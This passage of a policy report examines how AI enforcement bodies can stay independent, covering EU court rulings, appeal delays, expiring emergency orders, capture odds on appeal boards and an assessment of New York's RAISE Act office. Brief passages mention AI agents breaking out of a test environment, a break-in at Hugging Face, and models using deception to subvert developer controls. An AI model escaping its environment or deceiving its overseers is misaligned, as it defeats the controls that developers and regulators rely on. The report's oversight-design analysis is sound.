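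It is harder to tell whether a rule is general in a field with few companies. A legislature could exempt every developer that meets certain conditions on revenue, location and release date, and only one might qualify. Applying the old rules to anything a developer has already done would stop the legislature from exempting it from an open case, but not from writing an exemption to fit its next model. Before the vote, the body could publish a list of the companies that would benefit.

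The words "in private" also leave a gap, because a minister can put pressure on the body by going on television to demand leniency for a developer. Where the constitution permits it, the law should forbid all directions in individual cases. In the United States, requiring the president to publish them may be the most that *Slaughter* allows. Ministers should still be able to send the body evidence, such as intelligence about an attack, if the body records who sent it and when.

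A later case suggests that the rule gives politicians too much power in some fields. White & Case's *European Court of Justice on Independence of German Energy Regulator* describes a 2021 judgment, C-718/18, about the agency that sets charges for using Germany's electricity and gas networks. The German government had issued regulations telling the agency how to calculate the charges, down to which price indices and interest-rate benchmarks to use. The regulations were public, general and forward-looking, but the Court of Justice held that they violated the agency's independence because EU law gave the choice of method to the agency. Parliament could not take that choice away either.

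The Court saw no conflict with democracy, because EU legislation already set detailed limits, and parliament or the government could still appoint the agency's leaders. People affected by a decision could also appeal it to a body independent of every government, according to *CJEU Case C-718/18 / Judgment* (2021), a summary by the EU's fundamental rights agency (FRA).

The law firm Becker Büttner Held warned that the German agency could become a "super-agency" that largely made its own law, according to Clean Energy Wire's *European court strengthens independence of German network regulator*. White & Case adds that German courts give the agency broad discretion and review it only lightly, so neither parliament nor the courts would control it properly. The objection is reasonable, though law firms with energy clients have an interest in making it.

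It would be even stronger for AI, because the AI Act has much less detail on how to measure systemic risk than EU energy law has on network charges. A legislature should therefore keep the power to decide how much risk the public should accept. The enforcement body could choose the tests and decide whether a particular model passes. A minister who could rewrite the tests could use that power to decide individual cases, even if every change was public.

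### When an appeal outlasts the model

Court review protects companies and the public only if it comes soon enough to matter. On 27 June 2017 the European Commission fined Google about €2.4 billion for favouring its own price-comparison service in search results. The General Court, the EU's lower court, decided Google's first appeal on 10 November 2021, and the Court of Justice dismissed the second on 10 September 2024, more than seven years after the fine. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court of Justice upholds the fine of €2.4 billion* (2024) gives these dates.

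The General Court upheld the whole fine but annulled the part of the decision about general search, because the Commission had not proved that Google's conduct had even potential effects on competition there. The appeal took too long, but otherwise it did roughly what a good appeal should do.

Google had to change its conduct long before the appeals ended. The European Commission's *Antitrust* (2017) gave it 90 days to comply or face penalties of up to 5% of its parent company's average daily worldwide turnover. Google then let competing services bid for places in its shopping results, but competitors said this did not solve the problem. The dispute was about whether Google's changes were sufficient, so Zenner and Koomen oversimplify when they write that the conduct continued throughout the case.

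The order applied during the appeals because challenging an EU decision does not normally suspend it. The General Court of the European Union explains that judges presume the decision is lawful and suspend it only in exceptional cases. The company has to show that it has a plausible case and the matter is urgent, and the court then weighs the interests on both sides.

Two technology companies have tested these conditions. In September 2023 Amazon persuaded the General Court to suspend the company's duty under the Digital Services Act to publish a database of the advertisements on its site. A&L Goodbody's *EU General Courts refuse interim measures to suspend DSA obligations* reports that the Court of Justice later overturned the suspension. The Court of Justice accepted that publication might harm Amazon irreparably, but gave more weight to the public interest in applying the law without years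 of delay.

TikTok's owner, ByteDance, failed at an earlier stage, when the General Court refused in February 2024 to suspend its gatekeeper designation under the Digital Markets Act because it had not shown urgency, according to Chambers' *TikTok's request for suspension of gatekeeper status under Digital Markets Act dismissed*. But the court heard the main case on a fast track and decided it in about eight months, so a case need not take seven years, as Google's did.

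Even eight months may be too long for AI. Suppose a developer expects to sell a model for nine months before replacing it, and an appeal takes a year. If the regulator orders the model off the market on its first day, these are the results:

| | If the order was right | If the order was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| An appeal suspends the order | The dangerous model stays on sale for nine months | The developer loses nothing |
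| The order stays in force | The public is safe from the model | The developer loses nine months of sales |
| The order expires after 30 days unless renewed | The public is safe if every renewal succeeds | The developer loses one month if the first review finds the mistake |

In the first two rows, the interim decision settles almost everything, and the final judgment matters mainly as a precedent.

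A court choosing between those two rows could compare the expected losses. Let *p* be the chance that the order is wrong, *C* the developer's loss if a wrong order stays in force, and *H* the harm to the public if the court suspends a correct order. The court should keep the order in force if

*(1 − p) × H > p × C*

If *p* is 30% and *C* is €200 million, the expected loss from keeping the order is €60 million. Suspending it is worse if *H* is more than about €86 million. Nobody can estimate these numbers precisely for a new model, but the comparison shows why a risk of many deaths should usually outweigh lost sales. But the developer may never recover the lost income, because EU courts award damages against the Commission only for a sufficiently serious breach of the law.

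### Emergency orders that expire

An enforcer may also need to act before it has finished an investigation. The Commission can do this under the Digital Services Act, the Digital Markets Act and the AI Act's procedural rules. All three require initial evidence of a breach, but their other conditions differ. Prighter's *Chapter 4 (Art. 49 — 88)* reproduces the Digital Services Act provisions, and Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 20 - 43)* reproduces those of the Digital Markets Act.

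| | Digital Services Act | Digital Markets Act | AI Act procedural rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| What danger justifies an order? | Serious damage to users | Serious and irreparable damage to business or end users | Serious damage to health, safety or other public interests |
| When can the Commission issue it? | During proceedings | During proceedings | Before opening proceedings |
| How long does it last? | A specified period, renewable | A specified period, renewable | The rules set no limit |

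The emergency power in the AI rules is probably the strongest of the three because it lets the Commission keep a model off the market. It also has the fewest limits. The Commission could leave an order in place without ever opening the proceedings that lead to a final decision. The order could be challenged in court, but an automatic end date would protect the developer better. The Commission could put one in every order without new legislation.

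Acting before formal proceedings saves time. Jones Day's *European Commission Revives "Interim Measures" in Antitrust Investigations* (2019) explains that emergency orders in competition cases can take months, because the Commission must first send formal objections, open its file, hear the company and consult national authorities. In the case that prompted the article, the Commission issued its order against the chipmaker Broadcom about 16 weeks after sending the objections.

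The Commission recently used this competition power in a dispute over whether rival AI assistants can operate on Meta's WhatsApp. Houthoff's *A rare show of force* calls the dispute a test case for whether existing powers can cope with fast-moving markets. According to Steptoe's *Must Meta open WhatsApp to competing AI assistants*, the Commission relied on general competition law because none of the duties in the Digital Markets Act properly fitted Meta's conduct.

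The AI Act's emergency power could have a similar gap, since it also depends on a likely breach of the Act. If the Act's research exemption covers testing, as some lawyers think, the Commission might be unable to stop a developer's test even after a model had broken out of it.

A safer emergency power would let the head of the body block a model for 30 days. The full board could renew the order for another 60 days, but only if it had new test results or the developer had refused access. After that, the body would need a court's permission to extend it further. A mistaken or politically motivated order could then last only 30 days before someone other than the head had to approve it, and 90 days before a judge did.

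Because orders expire, a captured board could also be lenient simply by letting one lapse, without declaring the model safe. The law should therefore require the board to vote on every renewal and publish the result. If the board loses its quorum, a court should be able to extend the order briefly. None of this helps once a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, because people can keep their copies, so an emergency order has to come before the release.

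### How many votes it should take to overturn a decision

Suppose a company can appeal to a board of five reviewers who decide by majority. Each reviewer has a 20% chance of being captured, and the chances are independent. The probability that at least three are captured is

10(0.2)³(0.8)² + 5(0.2)⁴(0.8) + (0.2)⁵ ≈ 0.058

So the board has about a 6% chance of a captured majority, compared with 20% for a single reviewer. This reduction depends largely on the reviewers' independence. If one person appoints all five and, once captured, would choose only loyal reviewers, the risk returns to about 20%.

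Dividing the appointments helps only if no appointer controls a majority. This table assumes that each appointer independently has a 20% chance of being captured, and that reviewers always follow whoever appointed them.

| Who appoints the five reviewers | Chance of a captured majority |
|---|---|
| One appointer | 20% |
| Two appointers, choosing three and two | 20% |
| Three appointers, choosing two, two and one | 10.4% |
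| Four appointers, choosing two, one, one and one | 10.4% |
| Five appointers, choosing one each | 5.8% |

Adding a second appointer who picks only two reviewers does not change the result. California's privacy board, where the governor picks two members and three other appointers pick one each, fits the fourth row. In practice, the risks are rarely independent. Five appointers from the same party may act like one, and a large developer can lobby all of them.

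A designer might instead require more votes to overturn a decision, so that a few captured reviewers cannot reverse a good one. But this also makes bad decisions harder to correct. Suppose the five reviewers are independently chosen, honest reviewers always recognise the right answer, and captured ones always vote for the wrong one.

| Votes needed to overturn | Chance that a good decision is overturned | Chance that a bad decision survives |
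|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 5.8% | 5.8% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.7% | 26.3% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.03% | 67.2% |

Requiring four votes instead of three to overturn a decision protects about 5 more of every 100 good decisions, but lets about 20 more of every 100 bad ones survive. That might be worthwhile if the body rarely makes mistakes. If 90% of its decisions are good, requiring three votes produces about 5.8 wrong results in every 100 appeals, and requiring four produces about 3.2. If only half are good, requiring four produces 13.5, more than twice as many as requiring three. Companies tend to appeal the decisions they think they can win, so the share of bad decisions is probably higher among appeals than among all decisions.

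Wrongly lifting a block on a dangerous model may do more harm than wrongly keeping one, because the damage could be permanent. That is a reason to require four votes to lift a block. A mistaken block would then have a 26% chance of surviving the developer's appeal, which is easier to accept if blocks expire unless someone renews them. Independent appointments reduce both kinds of error, whereas changing the number of votes reduces one and increases the other.

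### Who reviews the reviewers

The appeal board can be wrong too, so its decisions need further review. Zenner and Koomen propose sending appeals first to the agency's board of appeal, then to the General Court and finally to the Court of Justice. Expert reviewers are useful at the first stage because EU judges usually defer to a regulator on complex technical questions and look mainly for obvious errors. Experts on a board of appeal could ask whether the regulator's test measured what it was meant to measure.

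In an ordinary appeal, the last reviewer can overturn everyone else, so a captured final board is enough to overturn an honest first board's decision. If two boards each have a 5.8% chance of a captured majority, the chance of a captured result is therefore not 0.3%. It would be that low if both boards had to agree before anyone could change a decision. Adding levels of appeal corrects some mistakes, but the last level's independence limits how much this can help.

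The last court to review a decision should therefore have the narrowest power. The Court of Justice hears appeals from the General Court only on points of law. A final court for AI cases could similarly check whether the body followed the law and considered the evidence, without deciding whether a model is safe. The court should publish its reasons and have no power to choose which developers to investigate.

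Each level of review also takes time. For a model with a short commercial life, one quick expert review followed by one court review may be better than three thorough reviews that finish after the model has been retired. A slower appeal could still settle the law for future models.

Someone has to make the final decision in each case, and will sometimes be wrong. A legislature that dislikes a final judgment can change the law for later cases, and voters can replace the legislators. Neither should be able to reopen the case, because a losing company would then lobby them to do so. Reviewers can re-decide a random sample of closed cases and tell legislators and voters how often the system fails. These reviewers don't need another reviewer with power over them, as long as they cannot change any result and a different team can later check the same files.

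## A worked assessment: New York's frontier AI office

New York is setting up an office to oversee the developers of the most capable AI models, under a law that takes effect on 1 January 2027. The office has made hardly any decisions yet, so an assessor has to work mainly from the statute.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on the condition that legislators amend it, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports her complaint that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) dates the final version to 27 March 2026. The final Act sets maximum fines of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, down from the $10 million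 and $30 million that an article on JD Supra gives for the earlier version.

Each protection below is marked "present" if the law clearly provides it, "partial" if the law leaves an important gap, "absent" if the law does not provide it, and "not yet knowable" if only the office's conduct can settle the question.

### What the office can and cannot do

The amended text, available from the New York State Senate, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers of these models with annual revenue above $500 million count as large. They must publish and follow a safety framework and must send the office, normally every three months, a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. All developers of these models must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours.

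The office can write rules, register large developers, charge them fees and review incident reports. It can't block a release, and the Act gives it no power to test a model.

Under the Act, no large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share of the office's costs. This resembles a licence, but the statement mainly contains names, addresses, owners and contacts, and the Act gives the office no safety grounds for rejecting one. The office can fine a company $1,000 a day for not filing, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1% of any large developer's revenue. The clause that sets this fine refers to a "large frontier model", a term the Act never defines, so a developer's lawyers may have grounds to dispute whether the fine applies.

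New York's frontier AI office, the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), is part of the Department of Financial Services, which regulates the state's banks and insurers. It hired its first full-time employee, deputy director Marc Gilman, in September 2026 (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). Registration opened on 10 November.

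The federal government may try to stop the law. President Trump's December 2025 executive order set up an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy, and a White House official told Spangler that the most restrictive states should not dictate national policy. Neither Spangler's article nor EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) mentions a lawsuit against the Act. If a court struck down one part, a severability clause would keep the rest in force.

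### Location and leadership

The office must "report to the superintendent of financial services", whom the governor appoints with the state Senate's consent, so it has two layers of political control above it. But the department has experience inspecting companies and holding hearings, and its main job is to supervise industries rather than promote AI. That separation matters somewhat because the state backs Empire AI, a $500 million public-private AI computing partnership that the Act exempts from its requirements.

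DIGIT also has other work. Hochul's January 2026 proposal for it covered online safety, social media, algorithmic pricing and chatbots, according to the National Law Review. A scandal over children and chatbots could easily take staff away from frontier models, so the location gets a partial mark.

The Act does not protect the head of the office from removal. It sets no term of office, no qualifications and no grounds for dismissal, although *Slaughter* does not stop a state from protecting its own officials. The superintendent could replace a head who annoyed the governor, or tell the head to drop a matter.

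Governor Hochul shows little sign of wanting to be lenient with the industry. In July, she ordered a one-year moratorium on building large data centres. But a later governor may want those data centres, and the Act would give the office no more protection then than it does now.

### Money and staff

Large developers pay for the office "in pro rata shares", and their fees must cover all direct and indirect costs of administering the Act. But New York's constitution requires an appropriation before money leaves the state treasury, so the governor and legislature could probably limit what the office spends.

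The Act also doesn't specify what the shares are proportional to. Suppose the office costs $5 million a year, five developers register, and one of them earns half of their combined revenue. That developer would pay $1 million if the shares were equal and $2.5 million if they followed revenue. The department would choose the formula, so each developer has a reason to lobby it.

A developer that doesn't pay on time owes "an amount equal to the assessments owed". This could mean a penalty on top of the original bill, which would double the cost, or just the original debt, which would make late payment nearly free. The Act has no reserve and no limit on one company's share, so funding gets a partial mark.

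The Act does not mention conflicts of interest among staff, but New York's general ethics law covers some of them. It bars former state employees from appearing before their old agency for two years, and from ever doing paid work on matters they handled personally. This would stop an official from leaving to argue a developer's case before DIGIT, but would do much less to restrict one who left to work on a developer's internal safety team. The Act also does not require a gap between working for a developer and joining the office, or make staff sell shares in the companies they supervise.

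Gilman was head of compliance at Theta Lake, which Spangler describes as an AI security company. This gives the office industry experience without a direct tie to a company it supervises, the kind of tie that caused the dispute over Ireland's privacy commissioner. The office has partial protection against staff conflicts of interest.

### Where the technical evidence comes from

Nearly all of the office's evidence will come from developers. They write the frameworks, carry out the risk assessments and decide what goes into the summaries. A framework must describe how the developer uses outside evaluators, but New York does not require an audit. Illinois will require one from 2028.

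The office might not receive a report of an incident like the break-in at Hugging Face. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) notes that most of the agents involved were copies of a research model that OpenAI had not released. The break-in apparently caused no death or injury, so most of the Act's definition of a critical safety incident does not apply. The remaining part covers a model that uses deception to subvert its developer's controls in a way that shows materially higher catastrophic risk, but it excludes tests designed to produce that behaviour. A test of hacking skill may not fall under that exclusion, but it is unclear whether escaping from the test involved deceiving OpenAI. A developer in the same position could therefore make a reasonable case for not reporting.

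DIGIT could close this gap itself, because the Act lets it consider additional reporting requirements that would help safety and transparency. A rule requiring a report whenever a model breaks out of a test environment would be a good early sign that the office is willing to use its powers.

New York is also setting up a research centre at Binghamton University that could give officials a second opinion. Slashdot's *New York Launches Nation's First State AI Testing Program* (2026) quotes a Politico report that Bloomberg co-founder Tom Secunda gave $30 million and that the state and its university system are adding $25 million. Hochul's office hopes the centre's researchers will examine developers' frameworks. According to SUNY, the university system, the centre would use Empire AI's computers, so it may not have to rent computing power from a company whose models it tests.

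The RAISE Act gives the centre no right to see an unreleased model, or even an unredacted framework. The centre can test public models but would need developers' permission to see the rest. The law therefore doesn't provide for an independent source of technical evidence, though the centre may be one in practice.

### What the public can see

The office must publish a list of the large developers that have filed disclosure statements. Developers may redact their published documents to protect trade secrets or security. They must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted originals for five years.

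Outsiders will learn much less about what the office does. Incident reports are exempt from New York's Freedom of Information Law. From January 2028 the office must send the governor and legislative leaders an annual report with anonymised totals. The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* says the office will publish this report, but the Act only requires the office to send it to those officials.

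A developer and the office can also agree on a schedule other than quarterly for the confidential risk summaries. A yearly schedule might be reasonable for a company that rarely changes its models, but it could also be a favour, and nothing in the Act would reveal that it was one.

The exemption from the information law covers reports but not the office's calendars and correspondence, so a journalist can request records of meetings with developers. A 2011 ethics law also required state agencies to record some appearances by outside representatives. The RAISE Act adds no requirement to log contacts, instructions from the governor or dropped cases, so the office gets a partial mark for published records.

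### Conduct and correction

It is too early to tell whether the office acts independently. The office has no enforcement decisions to compare, and its senior staff have not been there long enough for departures to be informative.

Companies have good protection against mistakes that hurt them. DIGIT must give notice and hold a hearing before it imposes a fine, and the company can then challenge the fine in court. For larger penalties, the attorney general has to persuade a judge.

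Someone who thinks the office is too lenient has far fewer options and no way to challenge its inaction. The office "shall" review incident reports from developers but only "may" review those from the public, and it doesn't have to reply to them. The Act gives nobody a private right to sue over a violation, and New York courts are generally reluctant to order an agency to use a discretionary power.

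The office may let developers follow a federal law, regulation or guidance document in place of New York's incident reporting rules if the federal standard is at least substantially equivalent. Under political pressure from Washington, a weak office could approve one that falls short. The Act limits the damage by requiring developers to send New York a copy of each federal report when they file it. The office must also withdraw its approval if the federal standard stops qualifying.

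### The attorney general's share of the power

DIGIT can punish only failures to register, correct false information or pay. If a large developer ignores its own framework, misleads the public about catastrophic risk or fails to report an incident, only the attorney general can seek the $1 million or $3 million penalty. The penalty clause does not cover smaller developers, even though they must also report incidents.

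In November 2026 Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to bring these cases, led by Cristy Phillips, formerly a special counsel in the office. EconoTimes reported that the unit was hiring. StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026) reports that the unit will also investigate potential harms and help develop policy.

New Yorkers elect the attorney general separately from the governor, so the governor cannot dismiss James or order her to sue a company. This makes it hard for a governor to use the Act against a developer for political reasons, because the governor would need the attorney general's help and then a court's agreement. But Hochul and James belong to the same party, and James stood beside Hochul when the governor announced Gilman's appointment. The legal separation would be easier to judge if political opponents held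 the two offices.

The division works less well against leniency, because the attorney general may not know about a violation. DIGIT only has to consider passing on incident reports and risk summaries "as appropriate". If the office fails to pass on one serious report in five, and the attorney general wrongly takes no action on one in five of the rest, only 64% of serious reports lead to action (0.8 × 0.8), assuming the failures are independent.

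The attorney general has other sources, including a whistleblower portal for tech workers. If half of the missing reports reached the attorney general through these sources, the figure would rise to 72%. It would be 80% if DIGIT sent everything automatically, a policy DIGIT could adopt without new legislation.

California's SB 53 has the same weakness and does not create a specialised office. The two laws require identical safety frameworks and use the same definition of catastrophic risk, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. California's emergency office normally gets incident reports within 15 days, compared with 72 hours in New York. New York also adds registration, fees, rulemaking and a higher penalty for repeat violations, so it should be better at collecting information, but its office is no more independent of the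 governor than California's emergency office. California's attorney general has investigated and sued OpenAI, while it is not yet clear what New York's AI unit will do.

### Results, and why they don't add up to a score

| Protection | Mark | What it secures | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Partial | The office is in a regulator, not a body that promotes AI | The superintendent can direct it |
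| Head and removal | Absent | Nothing | The head can lose the job over an unpopular decision |
| Funding | Partial | Developers must cover the costs | No fixed formula, reserve or limit on one company's share |
| Staff conflicts | Partial | General limits on work after leaving | Shares in developers and recent industry jobs |
| Technical evidence | Absent | Developers' own reports | No power to test; the Binghamton centre has no right of access |
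| Published records | Partial | A list of developers and an annual report to legislators | Contacts, instructions and dropped cases |
| Conduct | Not yet knowable | | Everything |
| Correcting harsh decisions | Present | Hearings and courts | |
| Challenging inaction | Absent | Nothing, though the attorney general can act separately | The office can ignore a report from the public |

Turning this table into a total score could hide a serious weakness. With two points for present, one for partial and none for absent, the office gets 6 out of 16, not counting its conduct. If the legislature fixed everything except removal, the score would rise to 14, but the governor could still have the head dismissed for pursuing a company the governor wanted to protect.

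Adding the marks assumes that a strong protection makes up for a weak one. Someone who wants to control the office will look for the easiest route, though. If *c₁*, *c₂* and so on are the costs of using each route, the cost of gaining control is

*min(c₁, c₂, …, cₙ)*

Making one route harder does nothing if an easier one remains open. The easiest route depends on who is trying. It is probably the superintendent for a governor and the choice of what to put in a risk summary for a developer, and better appeals would not close either route.

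Some protections do reinforce each other. A public record of instructions would make dismissing the head politically riskier, because voters could see which instructions came just before the dismissal. A score can't show this either, so an assessment is more useful if it lists each party that might interfere, its easiest route, and what would block or expose it.

### Three changes that would help most

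The legislature could protect the head of the office with a five-year term, removal only for stated causes and a ban on instructions about individual cases. The head should also be able to refer a case to the attorney general without the superintendent's approval. These changes would cost almost no money, but a bad appointee would be harder to remove, and voters could no longer hold the governor responsible for every decision.

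**The attorney general should receive every incident report and risk summary.** This would add little administrative work. But more people would hold sensitive information, which increases the risk of a leak, and developers might write more guarded reports if they knew a prosecutor would read them. I would leave out only technical details the attorney general doesn't need, such as instructions for repeating an attack.

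**The office should have access to models and people who can test them.** This would probably take new legislation, because the Act's rulemaking clause mentions reporting and publication but not testing. Ten evaluators at $400,000 each, including computing, would cost $4 million a year. If eight developers split this equally, each would pay $500,000, or at most 0.1% of a large developer's revenue. The legal risk may be a bigger problem than the expense, since a testing requirement would make the Act a more attractive target for the federal task force.

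### What to collect by the end of 2028

| When | Evidence | What would be worrying |
|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | The list of registered developers | A company that clearly qualifies is missing, and the office does nothing |
| First fee bills | The formula and each company's share | The office negotiates amounts privately |
| Throughout | Officials' calendars, and developers' lobbying disclosures | Meetings appear in only one of the two |
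| Throughout | Previous and next jobs of senior staff, and why they left | Departures soon after disputes with a developer or the governor |
| Throughout | Numbers of reports received, reviewed and sent to the attorney general | Few serious reports reach the attorney general |
| Early 2028 | The first annual report | It omits a type of incident that developers have disclosed publicly |

The portal requires a login, as Bot Mutiny's *NY RAISE Act* (2026) points out, so outsiders should keep dated copies of anything they submit. If a watchdog reports a well-documented incident and hears nothing for a year, its copy is evidence of inaction, but it doesn't explain why the office failed to act.

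An auditor with access to the confidential files could learn more. The state comptroller, whom voters elect separately from the governor, would be a good choice. If ten large developers file quarterly, the office will have about 80 risk summaries after two years, few enough for the comptroller's experts to read them all.

Comparing New York's totals with California's is an easier check, because the same developers will report under similar definitions in both states. If California's totals showed five incidents over a period and New York's showed two, someone should ask why. Some incidents might have had no connection to New York, or the states might have grouped them differently. A developer might also have told one state something it didn't tell the other. Narayan suggests that states could share the confidential reports through an existing platform for financial regulators, which would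 let officials compare them one by one.
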